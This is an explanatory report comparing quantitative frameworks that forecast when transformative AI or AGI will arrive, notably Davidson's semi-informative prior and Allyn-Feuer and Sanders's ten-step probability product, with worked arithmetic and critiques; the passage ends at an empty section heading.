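# Quantitative frameworks that argue transformative AI is unlikely before mid-century

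## What these frameworks forecast and how they differ

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Many of these forecasts are opinions from researchers or executives who were asked to name a year. A smaller number are calculated from stated inputs using a stated rule, so readers can change an input and see how the forecast changes. Several of these quantitative frameworks put transformative AI (AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution) decades away, or give it a low probability within about thirty years.

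These frameworks use quite different methods. One multiplies the probabilities of a chain of necessary steps. Another takes a base rate from the decades in which researchers tried to build human-level AI and failed. Others compare computers with the brain, model the parts of the economy that machines cannot speed up, or infer from interest rates what investors expect. The lowest forecast, a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a 2023 contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose judges had put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

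### A probability for every date

A forecast of this kind is a curve that gives the probability, for each future year, that the event will have happened by then. People quote different points on the curve depending on the context. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gave his own estimates as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The middle figure makes 2060 his median. Readers who saw the 2036 figure and the median separately could mistake them for different forecasts.

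The curves are also very wide. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines the curve of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon. Its most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of powerful AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects to naming a single year because a listener who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five.

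"Under 1% by 2043" and "median 2050" are different kinds of claim. The first puts an upper bound on the probability of transformative AI by 2043 but leaves later years open. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think transformative AGI is "rather likely" by 2100. The second gives the year by which the probability reaches 50%, but little information about how it is spread before and after. Holding both views would mean putting about 49 percentage points of probability in the seven years between 2043 and 2050. The leading 2023 estimates that Forethought reproduces are far more spread out, with 80% intervals that are all at least fifty years wide.

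Which forecaster counts as the greater sceptic can even depend on the date one picks. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), gives AGI a central estimate of 8% by the end of 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky reports 13% by 2060 from the same analysis. This curve never reaches 50% within the century, which makes it gloomier about the long run than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are. For the near term it is far more hopeful: its 8% is twenty times their 0.4%, and for a date six years earlier. (Tom Davidson offered his figures as a starting point for others to update with evidence about actual AI progress, so they were never meant as a final verdict.)

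### What counts as arrival

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can. Each framework uses its own threshold, and the thresholds differ widely.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the highest threshold for transformative AI. They define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They put human cost at $25 an hour, which has to cover running the system, a share of its training cost, and a robot body where the job needs one. This figure is deliberately generous, above the 90th percentile of human labour income. But they also require the systems to exist and operate at scale by the deadline. A conversational AGI as intelligent as a person would not count if it needed outsized computing resources, even if it wrote best-selling books and well-cited papers and advised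 governments. Robots able to do most human labour would not count either if they cost more than low-wage workers.

Davidson's definition is less demanding. It requires one or more computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money, but it doesn't require robots or deployment across the economy. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, forecasts the full automation of remote work. On the figures he uses, jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages.

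Economists who study growth usually use a different threshold, based on AI's effect on output. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30% a year. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) puts average growth since 1900 at about 3% a year, which doubles the world economy every 20 to 30 years, compared with every two or three years at 30%.

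Suppose that in 2042 AI does every office job as well as the best humans for $10 an hour, but no robot can fit a pipe or lift a patient. This would count as AGI for Davidson and as the automation of remote work for Erdil, but not as transformative AGI for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because plumbing and nursing are valuable work. Whether growth would pass 30% depends on how much the remaining physical jobs limit the rest of the economy. If the same system cost $100 an hour where a human costs $25, it would fail Davidson's test too.

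It would be easy to conclude that the 0.4% is low only because the bar includes plumbing. The arithmetic does not bear that out. Cheap, capable robots are one of ten steps in the calculation, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give that step 60%. Taking it out raises the result from 0.4% to about 0.7%. The cost requirement does much more of the work: they give only 16% to running costs falling below $25 an hour, and without that step as well the result would be around 4%. (This is rough, because each step assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded, so removing one should change the others.)

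### The frameworks side by side

Several of the methods rest on quantities of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps by a computer. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs it afterwards. Disagreements in this field often span several orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, while Erdil works with 10¹⁵, which is five to six orders of magnitude lower.

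The frameworks also differ in whether they count the computing used for training or for inference. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives Cotra's median forecast as 2050. Erdil asks when inference across all the world's AI systems will match the computing done in all human brains.

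| Author | Year | Method | What the forecast is about | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Computing needed to train a system comparable to the brain | Transformative AI | Median 2050 |
| Davidson | 2021 | Base rate from decades of effort without success | AGI: virtually any cognitive task at human cost | 8% by 2036; 20% by 2100 |
| Davidson | 2021 | Growth theory and economic history | World growth above 30% a year by 2100 | No single figure: finds both explosive growth and stagnation plausible |
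| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | Product of ten conditional probabilities | Transformative AGI: nearly all valuable work, physical included, at $25 an hour or less | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Erdil | 2025 | Revenue trends with a slowdown, and inference computing compared with all human brains | Full automation of remote work | Median about 2045; about 30% by 2035 |

Two economic approaches do not fit the columns because neither produces a date directly. Growth models with "weak links" (tasks that stay slow or costly) show how much those tasks can limit output even when AI does everything else very well. The interest-rate approach compares the real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation) with how high it should be if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon.

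Cotra and Erdil are borderline cases. A median of 2045 means that arrival before mid-century is more likely than not, and a median of 2050 gives it even odds, so neither forecast supports the claim that arrival by then is very unlikely. Erdil says that most people in the world would find his view quite aggressive, but within the AI field his date is considered late, and Forethought uses it as the standard example of long timelines. Both frameworks are still relevant to the sceptical case because a sceptic can accept their reasons for delay and give them more weight than Cotra or Erdil did. But of the dated forecasts in the table, only Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast and Davidson's prior give low probabilities for the next few decades.

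### Models and polls in 2026

Polls report the median date or probability that people give when asked. Models calculate one, but they also rely on judgment because somebody has to choose the inputs. Davidson weighted the different versions of his model by intuition, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders comment "Hard to say" on the 60% probability they give to the discovery of suitable algorithms. Unlike a poll, though, a model lets readers see where the guesses are.

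The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, along with superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting contests). It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median year of 2047.

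People can easily drop the "if" when they repeat the headline. Multiplying the conditional forecasts by the 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls after 2050. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions do not multiply exactly. Even so, 20% by 2039 is fifty times the probability Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for 2043, though the 20% is for an easier target.

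Some evidence suggests the panel errs on the slow side. It also forecast the length of software task, in human working time, that the best AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This record covers near-term progress, so it is weaker evidence about the arrival of AGI decades from now.

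A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites, produced a median of 2047 or 2116 depending on the wording of the definition. Forethought notes that the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus fell from about fifty years to about five within five years, though the community's distribution was still very broad in 2026. At the end of 2025, a combined forecast from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all had shortened their estimates and that none looks especially reliable.

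The shortest modelled forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Its model extrapolates AI performance and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would value above its whole staff of human programmers. The group's August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the dates only slightly earlier.

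Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in the group's most aggressive model-based forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace all human AI researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That capability is close to the one Davidson was forecasting, which had an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 under his prior. Their forecast does not cover robots or deployment across the whole economy, so it contradicts Allyn-Feuer and Sanders less directly.

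Some people at the leading laboratories also began to expect AGI sooner, though they define it more loosely. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years off, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026); by October 2026 he was saying two to three years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) explains that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His definition does not include cost. His colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported in November.

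Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. Ramez Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer. Using data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI manages much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task it completes with 80% success also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail. The acceleration METR measured was at Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different laboratories.

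## Estimating the chance from decades without success

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a meeting at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956, and they have not yet succeeded. That record is evidence about how hard the problem is, even for someone with no view on how AI works. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a yearly bulletin with the number of AI researchers, the computing they used and the fact that AGI has not arrived. He asks how likely that person should think AGI is, and calls the resulting probability a "semi-informative prior". A prior is a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence. This one draws on common sense and the history of other technologies, but not on what AI systems can do.

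### Laplace's rule

Estimating a chance by dividing past successes by attempts gives zero when there have been no successes, which would mean AGI can never happen. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a better method, which he illustrated with sunrises. Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days. Laplace assumed that sunrise has a fixed but unknown chance each day, and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. After N sunrises in a row, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This equals the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

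For AI, each year is a trial, and a year without AGI corresponds to a sunrise. Davidson counts 64 failed years by the end of 2020, which gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021. This annual chance falls slightly with each further failure, and the chance of success at some point in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is about 20%.

Applied from 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. This is too optimistic, because very ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The 20% estimate rests on the same optimistic starting point. The rule's result also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Both problems arise because Laplace's rule assigns a 50% chance of success to the first trial, whatever its length.

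### A lower starting point

Davidson keeps the imaginary observations but changes their proportions. Suppose the record before 1956 contains one imaginary success and a large number of imaginary failures. The fraction that are successes is the first-trial probability, f, so there are 1/f imaginary trials in all. After n real failures there are 1/f + n trials and still only one success. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore:

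1/(1/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case where f is 1/2. The number of imaginary successes can also vary, and it controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the chance starts at 1/100 a year, 50 failures lower it to 1/150 with one imaginary success, 1/200 with half of one, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the last two changes unreasonable and mostly uses one imaginary success.

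His central value for f is 1/300. This amounts to guessing, before any work began, that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years of effort and a 50% chance in the first 300 years.

The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is one minus the product of the chances of failing in each, which simplifies to m/(1/f + n + m − 1). If 70 years had passed without success by the end of 2026 and f is 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2050, 24 trials later, is 24/393, or about 6%.

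| First-trial probability | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | AGI by end of 2036, judged from end of 2020 | AGI by end of 2050, judged from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 4.2% | 6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 1.5% | 2% |

The 2036 column contains Davidson's published results, which the formula reproduces. The 2050 figures are new calculations that apply his formula to a date he did not use.

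In this version of the model, seventy years of failure do little to justify a very low estimate. Someone who started with a yearly chance of 1/1000 has moved only to 1/1070, so if they now give AGI a 2% chance by 2050, almost all of their pessimism comes from where they started. Someone who started with Laplace's 50% would now give AGI about a 25% chance by 2050. The failures are therefore enough to rule out confidence that AGI will arrive by mid-century, but they alone can't lower the estimate to 2%. Davidson makes the same point about 2036, for which a figure much below 5% requires having expected at the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Getting Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% by 2043 from the same formula would require an f of about 1/5000, though they are forecasting a harder milestone than Davidson is.

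### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Since f matters so much, the choice of its value needs some support. Davidson looks for that support in reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar enough to AGI to provide a base rate.

He gives most weight to technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build and that experts thought possible. He lists 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years, but discounts the list because it leaves out fields that failed. His conservative estimate gives such a field a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century, which yields the 1/300. His optimistic estimate, 50% within 50 years, yields 1/50. He thinks anything below 1/3000 would be hard to defend, because it would mean only about a 3% chance of success after a hundred years of sustained work.

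Two other classes give upper bounds on f. The first is the transformative technologies that scientists are trying to develop, since the reasoning used for AGI should apply to them too. Davidson supposes that there were ten of these in 2020 and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade, which implies that f is below 1/100. The second is technologies that have transformed work and society. If this has happened twice, and if the chance of it happening in a given year depends on the amount of technological progress that year, f should be below 1/130.

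The best data come from mathematics, where the research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved each year. But proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI, and Davidson considers mathematics the least informative of the four classes.

He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and says a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by at least a factor of three in either direction. That margin covers roughly the whole range in the table above, from 2% to 12% by 2050.

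### Counting researchers or computing instead of years

A year in which tens of thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a handful do, so Davidson tries two other definitions of a trial.

Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He uses percentages because research tends to have diminishing returns, and because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the work required. He sets f for these trials by comparing AI with an ordinary field. The number of researchers in American R&D grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and if AI had grown at that rate, he would keep the results from calendar-year trials. But the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades, which gives AI roughly two and a half times as many trials per year and raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. If he had assumed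 that an ordinary field grows by 8.6% a year, the chance would have been 5%.

The other definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop an AI system. To use it, Davidson has to convert computing into an equivalent amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Total research roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson counts five doublings of computing as one doubling of research. He then assumes that computing will be a hundred times cheaper in 2036 than in 2020, and that the largest training run will cost between $100 million and $100 billion. A $100 million run gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, and a $100 billion run gives 13%. His central figure for this definition rises to about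 15% when he averages in versions based on the computing done by brains and by evolution.

His final estimate mixes all three definitions and leaves some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of the trials | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
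| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The 2060 figures are those Karnofsky reports from the analysis. The weights are starting values, and versions that made AGI likely before 2020 lose some of their weight because AGI did not arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives about 11% before 2050. The curve rises slowly after that, partly because Davidson assumes that growth in the number of researchers drops back to about 4% a year after 2036 and that spending on the largest training run stops rising, so trials come more slowly.

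All of these figures date from the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. He meant this for readers in 2021 who felt they could already rule out AGI within the next few years. Those years have now passed without AGI, so 4.6% is the fairer figure to quote today. Much of the drop is because eleven years are left instead of sixteen.

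### How arbitrary are the inputs?

A critic can object that the first-trial probability, f, is a guess presented as a base rate. Academic reviewers of the report suggested other reference classes, including immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Anyone who thinks AGI belongs with those will choose a much lower f. Davidson answers that most relevant experts think AGI is possible, that a serious field is working on it, and that human beings already show that general intelligence can exist. This seems a good enough reason to leave out alchemy, but it does much less to settle whether f is 1/100 or 1/1000.

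Davidson may also have counted the failures twice. He picked his range in 2021, knowing that more than sixty years of work had not produced AGI. If that knowledge led him to choose a lower f, and he then lowered the estimate again for the same sixty years, the result is too low. He also did not test the method on other technologies. He suggested trying it on the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, but left this for later work, so his report has no evidence that the method's probabilities tend to be right.

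The start date is a much smaller problem. With f at 1/300, the chance by 2036 is 4.8% with a start in 2000 and 4.1% with a start in 1945. It falls to 0.22% with a start in 5000 BC, which one could choose on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since the beginning of civilisation. But this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights the years by how much technological progress they brought, everything from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to only 139 trials, and the chance rises to 3.1%.

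A constant chance of success is unrealistic, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tried versions in which researchers must solve several independent parts of AGI, keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25%. The chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred, because these versions put less of the probability in the early decades, which have already passed. Anyone who thinks that requiring many parts also makes AGI take longer overall has to lower f separately.

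### Growth since 2021

When each trial is a percentage increase in computing, a few years of rapid growth can include many trials. All of those trials have failed, so it might seem that the computing-based estimate should have fallen sharply.

The size of the effect follows from Davidson's central inputs, though the arithmetic from here to the end of this sub-section is this report's own. An f of 1/300 means even odds of AGI within about 300 years of normal growth in research. At 4.3% a year, that is 18 doublings of research, which equal 91 doublings of computing at his exchange rate, or about 27 orders of magnitude. By 2020 computing had already grown by about 18 orders of magnitude, because its price had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude since 1956 and spending on the largest run had risen from an assumed $1 to about $4.6 million for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The chance of AGI over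 the next m orders of magnitude is then roughly m/(45 + m). This formula reproduces his 7% for the $100 million run and comes close to his 13% for the $100 billion one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run of 2026 used a thousand times as much computing as GPT-3, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three more orders of magnitude would then have passed without producing AGI, so the 45 would become 48, and the chance that the next tenfold increase produces AGI would fall from 2.2% to 2.0%. If computing then grew another thousandfold by 2036, the chance of AGI by that year would be about 6%. It would still be about 6% if the growth since GPT-3 had been a hundredfold or ten-thousandfold.

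So the remaining room for growth matters far more than how many trials the industry has used up since 2021, and this can help the sceptic. The $100 million scenario allowed for about a 2,000-fold increase over GPT-3 by 2036. If a thousandfold increase had already happened by 2026 and that ceiling held, only one more doubling would remain, and the chance of AGI from it would be under 1%.

The choice between computing-based versions affects the result more than the 2026 figure does. In one version, Davidson spreads most of the probability evenly between 10²¹ FLOP, his estimate for running a brain for two weeks, and 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate for all of animal evolution. With the same thousandfold growth to 2036, this version gives about 16% instead of 6%.

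Counting researchers changes the estimate less. If total research keeps growing at 11% a year and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives is about 5% by 2036 and 11% by 2050.

### Leaving out what AI can do

The most serious objection is that the estimate ignores visible progress. The person in isolation would give the same probability for 2036 whether the best AI of 2026 could write software or could only play chess. Davidson lists this as one of the method's weaknesses and accepts that, for some people, the missing evidence is the most important kind. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were so far from AGI. Today it probably makes them too low, since forecasters who follow AI capabilities closely, such as Lifland and his colleagues, give much higher probabilities for the next few years.

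Davidson expects readers to make up for the omission with other evidence, such as expert surveys, economic trends and Cotra's estimate of the computing needed. He says the more they trust such evidence, the less they should lean on his report. He also says the method is not much use when people can measure how far they have come towards a goal and how fast they are moving, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip. People now disagree about whether anyone can do this for AGI. Readers have little need for this prior if they think benchmark trends measure the remaining distance, but they have reason to stay closer to it if they share Naam's doubts about benchmarks.

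Karnofsky uses the prior to decide how strong the case for AGI needs to be. His own probabilities are higher than Davidson's, but he thinks the gap is small enough for ordinary evidence to close. By Bayes' rule, raising the probability of AGI by 2060 from 13% to Karnofsky's 50% takes evidence about seven times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.6% to 50% takes evidence about twenty times as likely. That is a lot of evidence, but a few strong, independent findings could provide it.

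Other evidence could also lower the estimate. Suppose someone knew in 2020 that AGI still needed three independent breakthroughs, and that researchers had been attempting each of them since 1956. Even with Laplace's generous 50% for the first trial of each, the chance of having all three is 0.8% by 2036 and 22% by 2120. Davidson leaves this calculation out of his main estimate because it depends on contested judgments about the state of AI. The result also depends heavily on the breakthroughs being independent. If researchers had already solved 997 out of 1,000 such problems, the calculation would still give the same chance of solving the last three as if they had solved none of the others.

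## Multiplying the probabilities of necessary steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also multiply the probabilities of separate requirements, but they use ten steps and do not assume that the steps are independent. They estimate each probability assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Readers have mostly argued about whether the estimates reflect that assumption and whether AGI requires all ten steps.

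### The contest and the authors

Open Philanthropy (2023) defined AGI for its contest in much the same way as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, but it also welcomed essays on related ideas such as human-level AI, because its main concern was the danger from advanced systems. Some of the gap between Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% and the judges' 10% to 45% may therefore exist because they were forecasting different things. In the discussion that followed, Sanders said AGI was far more likely than transformative AGI by 2043.

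The essay did not win a prize, which is weak evidence against its 0.4% estimate. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions and six winners. The rules gave two-thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the concepts. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not pricing in advanced AI within thirty years, so the judges were willing to reward a sceptical case. Schukraft adds that the judges liked some entries whose conclusions they rejected, and that another panel could reasonably have chosen differently.

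Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics. Sanders has one in applied physics, for work on possible replacements for the silicon transistor, and then advised semiconductor companies. Both also cite their forecasting records. Allyn-Feuer warned in January 2020 that the new coronavirus might kill tens of millions of people, and in 2016 he rejected the car industry's claim that self-driving cars that worked in most conditions would be on the market by 2021. Sanders came 15th out of about 10,000 in SciCast, a technology forecasting tournament.

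*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* drew a long argument in the comments when it was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that this kind of calculation would have done well on historical cases. He treated the co-authors' forecasting records as a large part of the evidence in its favour and asked what questions they had forecast. Sanders, a co-author, answered that the questions covered topics such as the efficiency of solar cells and whether Amazon would offer drone delivery by a certain date, mostly over months or a few years. He advised against giving his record much weight. His record does suggest that he can tell a 3% chance from a 30% one, but not that multiplying ten estimates works over two decades.

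### The ten steps

The calculation uses the chain rule of probability. For any ten events, A₁ to A₁₀, the probability that all of them happen is:

P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × … × P(A₁₀ given A₁ to A₉)

The rule is exact even when the events influence each other, as long as each number is the correct probability given that the earlier steps have succeeded. One commenter objected that multiplying is only allowed for independent events, and that cheap AGI and a huge expansion of chip production are surely correlated. Sanders agreed that they are strongly correlated but said the estimates already allow for this, since the 46% for chips and power is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded and would otherwise be much lower.

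| Step | Probability by 2043, given the steps above | Running product | Final result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 0.7% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | 1.0% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, good robots, invented and produced at scale | 60% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
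| Massive expansion of chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 0.74% | 0.6% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% | 0.6% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% | 0.4% |

The authors estimated the probabilities, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The first five steps are things people must invent or build, and the probability of achieving all five is 1.1%. The other five are interruptions that must not delay the project past the deadline. The probability of avoiding all five delays is 38%, leaving a 62% chance of derailment.

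### How far the result can move

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to put in their own numbers, and predict that readers will find it hard to get above 10%. They think even 3% is unlikely. Reaching 10% would take an average of 79% per step, and 3% would take 70% (these are geometric means, the single value that would give the same product if used for all ten steps). Their own average is 58%. Whether 79% is unreasonably high depends on how hard one thinks the steps are.

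They also divide the steps into software (algorithms and learning), hardware (running costs, robots, chips and power) and sociopolitical factors. They claim that the result stays under 10% even without the software and sociopolitical factors. This is correct, because the three hardware probabilities multiply to 4.4%. But the low forecast isn't robust, because it depends on which steps one removes. Without the hardware steps the result is 9%, and with only the software steps it is 24%. The claim mostly restates the low hardware estimates, especially the 16% for running costs, so anyone who rejects that figure has no reason to accept the claim.

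The table is also slightly misleading for readers who change one number at a time, because the chance of derailment depends on how early AGI would otherwise arrive. Sanders explains that he and Allyn-Feuer expect transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043 at all, to come near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years would push it past the deadline. With more slack, the same war or depression would matter less. Suppose a reader gives each of the first five steps 80%. Leaving the derailment figures alone produces 12%. If the earlier arrival also halves the chance of derailment, the result is 23%. (The halving is only an illustration, since the authors do not publish a figure for this case.)

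### The same steps by 2100

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also apply the ten steps to the year 2100 and get 41%. They give no figure for 2050. The closest they come is a reply in which Sanders says that, without much thought, he might guess 3% by 2053. Together with the 0.4% for 2043, that would put his figure for 2050 between 0.4% and 3%.

| Deadline | Probability of transformative AGI | Average probability per step | Average chance per year since the previous date |
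|---|---|---|---|
| 2043 | 0.4% | 58% | 0.02%, counting from 2023 |
| 2053 | 3% (an offhand guess) | 70% | 0.3% |
| 2100 | 41% | 91% | 1% |

The yearly chance of transformative AI in the second half of the century is about fifty times what it is before 2043. Sanders expects an S-shaped curve. His forecast for 2043 is low mainly because he thinks twenty years is too short to build the factories, collect the training data and recover from setbacks. He says he is much more open-minded about forty years.

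The authors also use the 2100 figure to defend their method. They admit that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they ask whether theirs is fair. The same ten steps give 41% for 2100, so the number of steps alone does not force the answer down. This answers the crudest version of the complaint. But a method that gives a sensible answer for a later deadline can still be badly wrong about an earlier one, because the estimates for the earlier deadline leave far more room for the errors described below.

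### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. With even odds at each stage, his chance came to about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later used this case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. In his account, a forecaster can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including one that later happens, by listing enough stages on the way to it, giving each a reasonable-looking probability and multiplying.

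This method can go wrong in two main ways. The forecaster may overlook alternative routes and so treat some stages as necessary when they aren't. Or the forecaster may judge each stage by how it looks today rather than assuming that all the earlier stages have succeeded. For example, a candidate who is still ahead after the first primaries has shown that many of the early doubts about him were wrong, so those doubts should count for less when estimating his chances at the next stage.

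Several commenters on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* suspected the paper of this fallacy. One commenter thought it was premature to call it a fallacy, because Yudkowsky had based it on two examples and only one has a known outcome. The examples were Silver's forecast and the commenter's own estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead so that later medicine might revive them) will work. The commenter added that businesses regularly estimate sales by multiplying the shares of visitors who go on to each next step before a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate.

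The comparison with sales supports the chain rule itself more than its use in forecasting AGI. A shop can count how many of the people who filled a basket went on to pay, so it observes the conditional probability directly. A forecaster has no such data on how often cheap robots follow the invention of AGI algorithms, and has to imagine a world where the algorithms exist and estimate the probability from there. The fallacy describes how badly people make that kind of estimate.

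### Steps that succeed or fail together

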